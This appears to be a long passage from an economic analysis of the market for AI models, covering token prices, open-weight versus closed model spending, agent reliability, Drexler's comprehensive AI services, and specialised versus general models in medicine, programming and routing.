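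Businesses usually reach a model through an API, which lets their software send it requests. They pay by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a word. A closed model is available only from its maker and the maker's partners. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so many companies sell access to the same one and competition keeps its price low. The best records of what buyers choose come from OpenRouter and Vercel's AI Gateway, two services that pass requests on to hundreds of models. Both mainly serve software developers.

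### Spending in the second half of 2026

The newest figures give some support to the idea that demand is levelling off. Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, paid use on OpenRouter rose 44-fold and spending rose 7.6-fold, while the average price per token fell 83%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). But in the latest four-week comparison, use rose 39% and spending did not grow.

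OpenRouter tracks the price elasticity of demand for AI, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises for each 1% fall in price. When the elasticity is above 1, total spending rises as prices fall. It dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth.

This is weak evidence of saturation. Firms that were adopting AI in the spring would have bought more of it even if prices had not fallen, so the early figure probably overstates the effect of lower prices. Total spending can also stall while buyers still pay a lot for the best models. If every firm used the best model for all its work and then moved half of that work to a model at a tenth of the price, total spending would fall by 45%, even though firms would still pay full price for the best model on the other half.

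Buyers have moved a great deal of work to cheap models. In the week to 22 November, six Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, 2026). Vercel's figures allow a comparison of tokens with money. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Price per token of other models, relative to open-weight |
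|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | under 4% | about 10 times or more |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6 times |
| August | 56% | 14% | 8 times |

The June figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and the August figures come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026). By August, open-weight models processed most of the tokens, but 86% of spending still went to other models. Total spending grew 37% in July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), so spending on those other models grew by about 30% even though their share of spending fell.

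The contrast is sharpest for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which collected 65% of July's spending but processed 30% of the tokens. In coding, the Chinese company DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens, while Anthropic collected more than four fifths of the spending. Vercel points out that its customers can switch models by changing one line of code. They may still have to retest their software, but they probably would not pay several times as much if the cheaper model did the same job.

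The average price per token fell 13.6% in July only because buyers changed which models they used; with June's mix, it would have stayed about the same. A quarter of the larger teams cut their cost per token by more than 30%, and another quarter paid at least 20% more per token. The teams that cut their costs had typically been paying well above the average, while those that paid more had been below it. Perhaps teams were learning which jobs needed a good model. Some of the movement may also be chance, since a team with an unusually expensive month tends to have a more ordinary one next. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the average price fell a further 23.2% in August.

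Vercel's customers may not be typical. In June, only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran any open-weight model in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Neither gateway records what firms buy directly from model makers, and those sales have grown quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May, according to the data company YipitData (2026). That growth would be hard to explain if most buyers had lost interest in expensive models.

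A set of discounts comes closer to an experiment. At the end of July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80% and that of the mid-range Terra by 20% (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*). It left its most powerful model, Sol, at full price. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that customers had lately seemed much more interested in price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compared use of the three models during a discount period from 27 July to 14 August. Daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and that of Terra 5.6-fold, mostly replacing use of other companies' models.

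Use of Sol also rose slightly, by a factor of 1.1. If Sol's users had thought Luna or Terra good enough, many would have switched, but hardly any seem to have done so, at least for three weeks. The large responses for Luna and Terra show how readily buyers change suppliers at the cheap end of the market, not how much AI they would use in total.

On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model. It passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, December 2026). Nobody knows yet how many developers will choose the cheaper model.

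In November, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among their examples. These firms evidently find the models good enough for some of their work, but this doesn't show how much they still spend on closed models. The chairs also consider the trend a security risk, which gave them a reason to emphasise its extent.

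Buyers also replace their models quickly. On Vercel's gateway, models have a half-life of six weeks and most traffic runs on models less than two months old (Cawley, 2026, *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*). New models can be better, cheaper or both, so fast turnover alone does not show that buyers want more capability.

### Price per token and price per task

Tokens are a poor measure of value, because a token may belong to a joke or a legal contract. They are also a poor measure of work, because models differ in how many tokens they use. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot built for long tasks, used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor when it came out in July. At the same price per token, a request would cost about twelve times as much. Google sells two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, at identical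 token prices, but Argon uses fewer tokens per turn, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog.

A buyer also has to count the cost of failures. Suppose one attempt at a coding task costs $1 with Opus and 10 cents with Ergo, and that they succeed as often as on Amazon's test. If an engineer has to repair each failure at a cost of *R*, the average cost of a task is

Opus: $1 + 0.15 × *R*

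Ergo: $0.10 + 0.35 × *R*.

Opus is cheaper overall when the repair cost *R* is more than $4.50, which pays for only a few minutes of an engineer's time. If both models became ten times cheaper, Opus would be the better buy whenever a repair cost more than 45 cents. Falling token prices can lead buyers to choose the better model, because the cost of failure starts to outweigh the cost of tokens.

The answer changes if software can check the result. The buyer can then try Ergo first and send only its failures to Opus. That costs 10 cents plus 35% of $1, or 45 cents on average, and succeeds at least as often as Opus alone. Ergo handles most of the tasks, but about three quarters of the money goes to Opus. A market of such buyers would look much like Vercel's figures, even though no buyer is saturated. The first edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* found that high-volume workloads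 used more than 30 different models on average, so some buyers do divide their work among models.

### What market studies found before the shift to open-weight models

Research with data up to early 2026 found little competition between open and closed models. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper from New York University, used 27 weeks of OpenRouter data and grouped 53 models into 20 products by maker and tier, from "value" to "flagship". It then estimated a nested logit model, which allows products of the same kind to be closer substitutes than products of different kinds.

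When the price of one product rose by 1%, use of another product of the same kind (open or closed) rose by 0.126%, and use of a product of the other kind by only 0.008%. The product's own use fell by about 0.78%, so sellers could raise prices without losing much business. The 0.78% estimate is sensitive to the assumed size of the total market, and rises to 1.10% if that market is 1.5 times the size of the observed one instead of twice its size. Individual models rarely changed price, so a product's average price often moved because its users had switched between its models, which is partly a response to prices. Lisk tried to correct for this using the number and quality of rival products.

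Lisk's data end in February 2026, and the separation has since weakened among the cheaper models. In July, Google's share of the tokens used for personal assistants on Vercel's gateway fell by more than half, while DeepSeek's more than tripled.

*State of AI* (2026), an earlier OpenRouter study of 100 trillion tokens, found almost no relationship between the prices of models and how much people used them. It concludes that closed models handle high-value tasks and open ones handle high-volume tasks of lower value. That may be right, but as with disk drives, a simple comparison of prices and use can hide how much buyers care about price.

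*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study. The researchers combined OpenRouter's prices and token counts with firm-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They measured capability with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that averages eight benchmarks, and they warn that one point on the index may not mean the same thing at different levels. The study replaces Fradkin's earlier *Demand for LLMs* (2025), which used OpenRouter's public lists of the apps running on each model.

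Demirer and colleagues estimated how demand responds to price in three ways. Comparing all open-weight models on the same day gave an elasticity of −0.55, which probably understates the response because better models cost more. Controlling for differences between models gave −1.08. Comparing companies that sold the same model on the same day gave −1.11. This last comparison holds capability fixed, so it measures how buyers choose between sellers of an identical product, not what they would pay for a better one. Even this measure is uncertain, because OpenRouter's software picks the seller for some customers, partly by price. No such estimate exists for closed models, whose prices rarely change.

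Jevons paradox is the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount consumed. The economist Torsten Slok applies it to AI because token prices have fallen more than 90% since 2023 while spending has doubled since late 2025 (Fortune, 2026). These figures cover different periods, so they cannot show how strongly demand responds to price. Demirer and colleagues thought the paradox unlikely in the short run, because total demand should respond less than demand for one seller's product. They allowed that firms might respond more over several years, and spending did grow several-fold in 2026.

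Demirer and colleagues' data on which models people used are more relevant to saturation. In December 2025, the most capable model scored above 0.7 on the index, but 90% of tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less. The researchers infer that for many uses, the best models' extra capability did not justify their price. Higher-scoring models would account for a larger share of spending than of tokens. If the other 10% of tokens cost five times as much per token, they would make up 36% of spending.

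The median capability of the tokens people bought also rose during 2025, from 0.30 to 0.44. Buyers could have got the same capability for much less, since the price of matching the 2023 model GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price for text sent to a model stayed near $1 per million tokens. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis interpret the rise as firms using lower prices to buy better AI, in a passage quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. A revised version of their paper appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026.

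This evidence against saturation is weaker than it looks, because makers of closed models often introduce a new version at the old version's price. Anthropic, for example, released Claude 4 Sonnet at the price of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A buyer who switches pays nothing extra for the improvement, so even Adner and Levinthal's "technologically satisfied" customers would switch, although some users kept Claude 3.7.

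New models mostly took users from the same company's older ones. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet arrived, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of rival makers' models barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast but not among the most capable, seemed to add new use without reducing use of other models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* likewise reports that demand for a new model rarely comes from users of other makers' models. The OpenAI discounts, however, drew users from other makers' models, which suggests that buyers of cheap models see makers as more interchangeable than buyers of the best models do.

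### The puzzle of the neglected open models

Something other than capability may explain closed models' high share of spending. Nagle and Yue (2025) found in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that closed models accounted for 80% of tokens and over 95% of revenue on OpenRouter, and cost about six times as much as open models. Yet the best open models usually matched the best closed models on benchmarks within three to six months.

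Nagle and Yue looked for cases on OpenRouter where buyers chose a closed model even though an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. They calculated that if those buyers switched, the average price paid would fall by more than 70%. Applying this to the whole market gives savings of about $24.8 billion for 2025, but that figure is very rough because OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market.

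If buyers passed over models that were both better and cheaper, they were paying for something other than measured capability. Nagle and Yue suggest that switching costs, trust in a brand, and reluctance to use foreign models influenced them. The benchmarks may also miss much of what closed models do well, as Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues. If so, some of the $24.8 billion would be a fair price for better work.

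Evidence from 2026 partly supports both explanations. Open-weight models accounted for about a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens in Nagle and Yue's study, but 69% of the OpenRouter tokens that the investor Tomasz Tunguz could classify in June, so some buyers had probably been slow to switch. Closed models kept most of the spending on Vercel's gateway, however, which suggests that they still offered something the open ones did not. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) warns that every measure of open models' adoption is very imprecise, and shares from different gateways are not directly comparable.

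### Tasks with a ceiling

Market-wide averages hide differences between tasks. Transcription, for example, has a natural limit because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Suppose a company transcribes 10,000 words a day and pays 5 cents to correct each wrong word.

| Accuracy | Wrong words | Cost of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | $25 |
| 99% | 100 | $5 |
| 99.9% | 10 | $0.50 |
| 100% | 0 | $0 |

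A company whose software is 99% accurate would pay at most $5 a day for a perfect replacement, however advanced the technology behind it. There is probably a similar limit on what buyers would pay for better routine translation or better answers to simple factual questions. The limit is higher where mistakes are expensive, as in a doctor's dictated notes. It may also rise if buyers find more demanding uses, as broadband customers did.

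Demirer and colleagues' data fit this pattern. In late 2025, the average capability of the models used was 0.32 for translation and 0.37 for trivia, compared with 0.47 for science and 0.51 for programming. Translation users also paid little, about $0.17 per million tokens of text sent to the model. But users with legal questions paid even less, $0.16, although they adopted new models quickly and mistakes in law can be costly. The price users pay is therefore a poor guide to how much a task matters. Users with legal questions may have found a cheap model that suited them.

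### Long tasks

An AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps, can fail because of a single mistake. If all *n* steps must succeed and each succeeds with probability *p*, the task succeeds with probability *p*^*n*.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

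Suppose a completed 100-step task is worth $100 and an unfinished one is worth nothing. An agent that is 90% reliable per step is worth almost nothing per attempt. At 99% it is worth about $37, at 99.9% about $90, and at 99.99% about $99. Willingness to pay therefore follows Adner's demand S curve, rising steeply before it flattens. Customers would seem indifferent to the early improvements and saturated by the last ones, even though they would pay much more for those in between.

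Where the curve flattens depends on the length of the task. Raising per-step reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% adds about $9 to the value of a $100 task with 100 steps, but about $54 if the task has 1,000 steps. As long as buyers have longer tasks worth handing over, a seller can keep adding value after the gains on short tasks level off.

Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for. An agent that is 99% reliable per step and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes does as well as one that is 99.9% reliable and repairs none. Mistakes also cluster in difficult tasks, so they are not independent. Both facts make extra reliability less valuable than the table implies. Good checking tools help cheap models most.

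METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

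Few businesses would accept a 50% failure rate on work they cannot easily check. If failure is equally likely in every hour of work, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours completes tasks of about 4 hours 90% of the time, and tasks of about 23 minutes 99% of the time. This leaves a lot of room for improvements that buyers could value. But METR's results measure what models can do, and a longer horizon brings in revenue only if somebody has a long task worth more than the cost of running the model.

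Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's earlier data to compare open and closed models. It concluded that both could do tasks of under eight hours, that only closed models could do tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and that open models would catch up on those about 4.4 months later. The comparison is based on the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, so buyers who need reliability might notice a difference between open and closed models on much shorter tasks.

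The delay also matters more as progress speeds up. When horizons double every 5.5 months, a delay of 4.4 months means the best closed models can handle tasks 1.7 times as long as the best open ones can. When horizons double every 3.6 months, the same delay means they can handle tasks 2.3 times as long. For any given task, however, a closed model's advantage lasts only until open models catch up. Its maker has to keep finding buyers with longer tasks, and a buyer who can wait a few months doesn't have to pay the higher price.

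OpenAI's researchers are an example of buyers with long, valuable tasks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. In October, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

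The figure shows how much AI a skilled person can find a use for when somebody else pays. It does not show what OpenAI would pay an outside supplier, because OpenAI runs its own models and pays their running costs rather than the list price. Researchers who do not pay for their own use may also use AI for work worth less than $2,400. A better test of saturation would compare firms' spending per employee before and after a more capable model arrives, with prices unchanged.

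### Being better than a rival

In some markets, the value of a model depends on what competitors have. Suppose two trading firms compete for $100 of profit a day. They split it equally if their models are equally good, and otherwise the firm with the better model takes everything. If a better model is released, buying it adds $50 a day to a firm's profit whatever its rival does. The firm's profit rises from $50 to $100 if the rival keeps the old model, and from nothing to $50 if the rival has upgraded. Both firms will buy the new model at any price below $50 a day. Afterwards they again earn $50 each, minus that price.

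The next model will be worth another $50 to each of these buyers, however good the current one is. Their demand never saturates, even though the upgrades leave them no richer as a group. Computer security is similar. A defence that was good enough last year may fail against attackers with this year's models, so the defender has no fixed functional threshold.

Search engine optimisation, the work of getting a web page to appear higher in search results, is also a contest, since one page can move up only if another moves down. Demirer and colleagues found that people using AI models for this work paid an average of $1.40 per million tokens of text sent to a model, about eight times as much as people using them for translation. This fits the idea that buyers pay more for quality when they have to beat a rival. However, search engine optimisation is only one small category of use, and its buyers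 may have had other reasons for choosing expensive models.

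## Specialised AI services or general agents

Buyers who have stopped paying for extra capability still have to choose between separate AI systems that each do one job and a general agent that takes on almost any task. Evidence that demand for capability is levelling off doesn't show which they will choose, because they may also care about how many tasks a system covers and how much it does without supervision.

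### Comprehensive AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) makes the best-known case for separate systems. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected AI research to produce a growing range of services, including services that develop new ones. Once the range covers nearly every task, the collection is generally intelligent even if no single system in it is. He called such a collection comprehensive AI services. Sotala (2020) defines a service as an AI system that does a particular task within set limits on its output, resources and time. A translation system qualifies even if it knows a great deal about engineering and history, because it applies that knowledge only to the text it is translating.

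Drexler argued against the idea that advanced AI would be a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. He claimed such agents "offer no compelling value". Buyers pay for what an AI system does, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and they care about its scope, quality, reliability and cost. If services can provide all of this, nobody has a practical reason to build something riskier.

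Drexler's claim is about demand. It implies that buyers would pay almost nothing extra for a general agent over a set of services. They would choose the agent only if that extra amount exceeded the difference in price. The claim requires buyers to be content with bounded jobs, each with a defined result and a limited budget. It does not require saturation, because his services can improve far beyond human ability and buyers may pay for every improvement.

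The claim is hard to test as Drexler stated it. His services include agents with bounded tasks and a coordinating service that gives the customer a single interface to the rest, so a customer might be unable to tell the bundle from a general agent. He wrote that anyone who thinks a general agent could offer more has either misunderstood the model or rejects it, for example as unfeasible. Researchers can test how much buyers will pay for breadth and for autonomy, and whether one system or many can supply them more cheaply.

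### Three products called specialised

People use "specialised AI" for products that have little in common.

| Product | What is limited | Main attraction |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly trained model | What the model has learned | Better or cheaper in one field |
| Cheap general model | How capable the model is | Low price for any easy task |
| General model sold for one task | What customers can do with it | Fits their work |

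The clinical system Doctorina is an example of a general model sold for one task. According to *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), its makers built it around existing language models and added components for clinical reasoning, patient communication and follow-up.

If buyers become saturated, cheap general models benefit most directly. A shopkeeper who wants help with letters and accounts can use one cheap model for both, and has no reason to buy two specialised ones. The shift towards cheap models on OpenRouter and Vercel is therefore not evidence of a shift towards specialised services.

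A narrowly trained model needs a different advantage, which is to perform better in its field than a general model that cost the same to train. Whether it does depends on how far skills carry over from one field to another.

### Skills that carry over

Suppose there are ten fields. One unit of training effort in a field raises a model's skill there by 1 and its skill in each of the other nine by *t*. A medical specialist spends one unit on medicine, so its medical skill is 1. A generalist divides its effort equally among the ten fields. Its medical skill is

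effort × (1 + 9*t*) / 10.

| Carry-over (*t*) | Generalist's medical skill, same budget | Generalist's medical skill, ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10.0 |

With the same training budget, a specialised AI service does better in its field than a general agent unless skills carry over completely between fields. But a general agent sold in ten fields has to be trained only once, so its developer may be able to spend ten times as much on training. Even a little carry-over then puts the general agent ahead in the specialised service's field.

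Carry-over plays the same role as preference overlap in Adner's 2002 model. Doctors and lawyers may want different things, but if their needs draw on the same skills, progress made for one group also helps the other. The benefit can be asymmetric. With the weights from Adner's disruption run, doctors would put 0.9 on medical skill and 0.1 on everything else, while general users would weigh the two equally. Doctors would then gain 86% as much from a general model's progress as from a medical model's, but general users would gain only 56% as much from the medical model's progress as from the general one's. The maker of the medical model is therefore in the position of the firm that lost its home segment.

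Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that three factors explained about 97% of the variation in language models' scores on standard benchmarks. They interpreted the largest factor as general capability. However, scores can be correlated even if no skill carries over between tasks. In the first row of the table, *t* is zero, yet a generalist with ten times the budget is ten times as good at everything. Benchmark correlations among general models also don't measure how well a narrowly trained model would have done with the same money.

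Comparing a broad system with a narrow one of the same size is more informative. Drexler describes a Google translation system that handled 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. A system for a single pair used just as many, and the broad system's translations were nearly as good as those of the best single-pair systems.

Drexler expected broad knowledge to improve narrow services like translation, but he expected the systems themselves to remain specialised. He argued that a single system learning everything would face diminishing returns, because fields like organic chemistry and customer relations have little in common. Single language models now translate, write code and answer medical questions, so systems have become broader than his argument suggested.

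A specialist can also benefit from carry-over by starting with someone else's general model. It can buy access to a closed model or download an open-weight one, and spend its own money only on what the model lacks. In the example, a medical firm that started from the generalist's skill of 2.8 and added one more unit of medical training would reach 3.8. A general model adapted for medicine is therefore a stronger competitor than one trained from scratch on medicine alone.

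### Training costs and model families

High scalability favours generalists in the 2016 model by Adner and colleagues, but only some improvements to AI are scalable in the model's sense. A company pays for training once, however many customers it has, so better training data can improve every answer without making any of them more expensive. But a model with more parameters costs more to run on every request, and so does one that works longer on each answer.

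The generalist in the 2016 model is also at a disadvantage because it can sell only one product. AI companies avoid this limit by selling families of models, such as OpenAI's Luna, Terra and Sol, and by letting customers choose how much effort a model puts into an answer. In the example where the two segments' tastes were 1 and 1.9, the generalist needed a scalability of 0.29 to break into a market held by specialists. If it could also sell a cheaper version, and the investment in the better version covered both, it would need only about 0.24.

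The effect on prices may matter more. In that example, a generalist that had to charge everyone the same price would stop serving low-end customers, leaving them open to a specialist. A cheaper version lets the generalist serve those customers without cutting the price of its best product, as long as customers who need the best product don't settle for the cheaper one.

A family of AI models sold at different levels of ability and price can serve customers who differ in how much ability they will pay for, but not customers who need something none of those models does. Similarly, a bigger newsroom in New York does not produce local news for Ocean County. A model family is therefore a greater threat to a specialist whose only advantage is a low price than to one that meets a different need.

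### What protects specialists

Confidential data may protect specialised services. Belcak, Heinrich and several co-authors, most of them at the chip maker NVIDIA, argued in 2025 for using small models inside AI agents. In a reply published by NVIDIA (2025), a reader, Alexei Novikov, pointed out that many financial institutions cannot send personal data or banking secrets to an outside company's model. They could run a small model themselves. This is a good reason for a bank to want a model on its own computers, but that model can still be general, because confidentiality only limits where it runs.

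Speed often works the same way. A voice assistant that takes ten seconds to reply may fall below customers' functional threshold, however good its answers are. Small models usually respond faster, but a small model can also be general-purpose.

Regulation can protect a specialist more directly. If a hospital may use only an approved system for a certain diagnosis, it won't buy an unapproved one, however low the price. The maker of a general model would have to pay for a separate approval for each use, which reduces the advantage of spreading its costs over many markets. The maker could instead leave approval to a company that sells the model for that one use.

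### Tests in medicine

Comparisons of general models with specialised clinical tools have reached opposite conclusions. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with OpenEvidence and UpToDate, two tools for doctors, and found that the general models were better. The study later appeared in *Nature Medicine*. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini answered 97.4% of medical licensing questions correctly, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. In open-ended medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark, the general models scored 77% to 88% and the clinical tools 61% to 63%.

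One reviewer of the study's first version wrote in the journal's *Peer Review File* that fundamental flaws in its design and inferences undermined its conclusions. Simon Spichak, who covered the dispute over the study for the medical publisher JMIR, noted a lack of independent evaluations and of evidence on whether either kind of AI improves patients' health.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the reverse. They collected answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. 149 doctors compared pairs of answers in their own specialties without knowing which system had written them. The table gives each system's win difference for accuracy, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

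| System | Win difference for accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21 |

OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it contacted completed the evaluation. About half of the participants had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence still came first among those without accounts, but by a smaller margin.

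One explanation for the conflict is that each study used questions from people who had chosen the kind of system that won. Feng and colleagues point out that the clinicians' questions in the *Nature Medicine* study came from an enterprise version of ChatGPT, and doctors may ask the two kinds of system different things. If so, the market is horizontally differentiated and both kinds can keep their customers.

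This cannot be the whole explanation, because both studies also used HealthBench. On a sample of its questions, the doctors in the later study preferred OpenEvidence for accuracy by 14 points, although it had scored well below the general models in the earlier study. The grading method probably matters, since HealthBench normally scores answers against fixed lists of criteria, whereas these doctors chose the better of two answers. The systems had also changed between the studies.

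Even if OpenEvidence is better for doctors, narrow training may not be the reason. Its biggest lead, 39 points, was in source quality, which depends on both the model and how the product finds and selects medical literature. Feng and colleagues credit engineering and customisation. They also gave the general models few special instructions. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, so asking it for fuller answers might have reduced its deficit.

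Customisation can be expensive. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* cites an evaluation in which clinical agent systems were modestly more accurate than ordinary language models, but in some settings used more than ten times as many tokens and took more than twice as long. Suppose an ordinary answer costs 2 cents, a customised one costs 20 cents, and the customised one is right 2 percentage points more often. The extra 18 cents is worth paying if a wrong answer costs more than $9. Many medical mistakes cost far more than that, so doctors may reasonably choose the specialised product, though someone asking trivia questions would not.

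A medical model's answers are also easier to test than its performance in practice. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) reports no conclusive evidence that narrowly trained medical models consistently beat general ones in everyday clinical work.

### Tests in programming and genomics

In competitive programming, a newer general model has overtaken a specialised system. In 2025, OpenAI compared its general reasoning models with a system it had designed for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The specialised system used hand-designed strategies for generating and selecting solutions. It placed in the 49th percentile under contest rules and reached the gold medal standard only under relaxed ones. OpenAI's later general model, o3, reached that standard under contest rules without those strategies.

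OpenAI had built the specialised system from one of its own general models, so this was not a test of narrow training from scratch. But it shows a risk in selling a general model adapted to one task. If most of the added value comes from working around the model's weaknesses, the next model may make the product unnecessary. Exclusive data, regulatory approval or a connection to the customer's records would be harder to replace.

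In genomics, a specialised service allowed small models to do well because software organised the work for them. *Nano Bio-Agents (NBA)* (2025) tested agents on GeneTuring, a set of genomics tasks. Agents using models with 7 to 10 billion parameters reached 85–97% accuracy. The software classified each task, identified the information needed and processed the results.

### Small models inside agents

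Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, generalise this idea. An agent's software often divides a large, varied job into small, repetitive requests, such as extracting a date or filling in a form, which make little use of a general model's other skills. The software may also need every answer in exactly the same format, which a small model can learn through extra training. Belcak and colleagues suggest recording an agent's requests, grouping similar ones, and training a small model for each group. They estimate that 10,000 to 100,000 examples would be enough.

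Belcak and colleagues report that running a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper than running one with 70 to 175 billion. They also estimate the share of requests to large models that small models could handle in three open-source agents: 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company; 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows; and 70% in Cradle, which operates computer programs through their screens. They judged these shares from the agents' designs and did not test them by replacing the large models.

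If every request costs the same and small models are 20 times cheaper, moving 60% of requests to them would reduce the total cost by 57%. The saving would be much smaller if the remaining requests were the long, expensive ones. For example, if the replaceable requests made up only 20% of the original cost, the saving would be 19%.

Reliability matters even more in long tasks. In the earlier example of a 100-step task, a model that is 99.9% reliable per step succeeds 90% of the time. If a small model with 99% reliability takes over 60 of the steps, the agent succeeds only 53% of the time. For a task worth $100, the expected loss is about $38, so a 57% saving would justify using the small model only if running the large model cost more than about $66 per task. If extra training made the small model as reliable as the large one on those steps, the saving would come without that loss.

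Researchers disagree about whether small models can do this. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a study of AI for hardware design, cites research finding that small models can now handle most real-world queries with far less energy. It also lists their weaknesses, including multi-step reasoning and unfamiliar inputs. Belcak and colleagues reply that a well-designed agent breaks complex problems into simple parts. But breaking them up correctly may itself require a capable general model.

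Belcak and colleagues concede that large models may still be cheaper because their makers serve many customers from the same hardware. For example, if a small model's hardware costs one-twentieth as much for the same capacity but is in use only 3% of the time, while the large model's hardware is in use 60% of the time, the two models cost the same per request. Belcak and colleagues say "the jury is still out" on this objection. They also accept that large models have a head start and that the industry's investments favour them.

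In his reply, Novikov raised a different challenge, reporting that some practitioners see large reasoning models as an alternative to carefully designed workflows. A company could give a whole job to one model instead of paying engineers to divide it into simple steps. The published response agreed that some people hold this view, but said small models can reason too. Neither side compared total costs, which would have to include the engineers' time.

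NVIDIA sells tools for adapting small models, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. In a later article, NVIDIA clarified that it expects agents to combine models, with small ones doing most of the routine work and large ones doing what small ones can't. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends the same arrangement.

### Routers

A combined system needs a router, software that selects a model for each request. A router segments the market by request rather than by customer. The same lawyer might need the best available model for a contract but only the cheapest one for a meeting reminder.

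Suppose that 80% of requests are easy, and that a cheap model costs 1 cent per request and a good one costs 10 cents. Perfect routing costs 2.8 cents per request on average, compared with 10 cents for always using the good model. If the router sends a tenth of the difficult requests to the cheap model, which fails on all of them, the average cost falls to 2.62 cents, but 2% of all requests fail. Routing then saves 7.38 cents per request before counting failures, so it saves money overall only if a failure costs less than about $3.70.

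A system can also try the cheap model first, as in the example of Ergo and Opus. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested this in 2023 with a system called FrugalGPT, which matched the best single model's performance at up to 98% lower cost. That saving depended on having a reliable way to judge the cheap model's answers.

Drexler had proposed something similar in 2019. He suggested representing tasks and services as points in a mathematical space, so that software could match each new task to the nearest suitable service. A router that did this could present many narrow services to customers as a single broad product. Such a product would combine the convenience of a general agent with the cost advantages of specialists.

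Who profits from this may depend on who owns the router. An independent router that always picks the cheapest adequate model makes suppliers compete for each request, which pushes prices for routine work towards cost. A company that routes requests only among its own models avoids much of this competition. But it can still lose customers to an independent router that gives similar results for less, even if it passes on some of the savings.

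### From tools to agents

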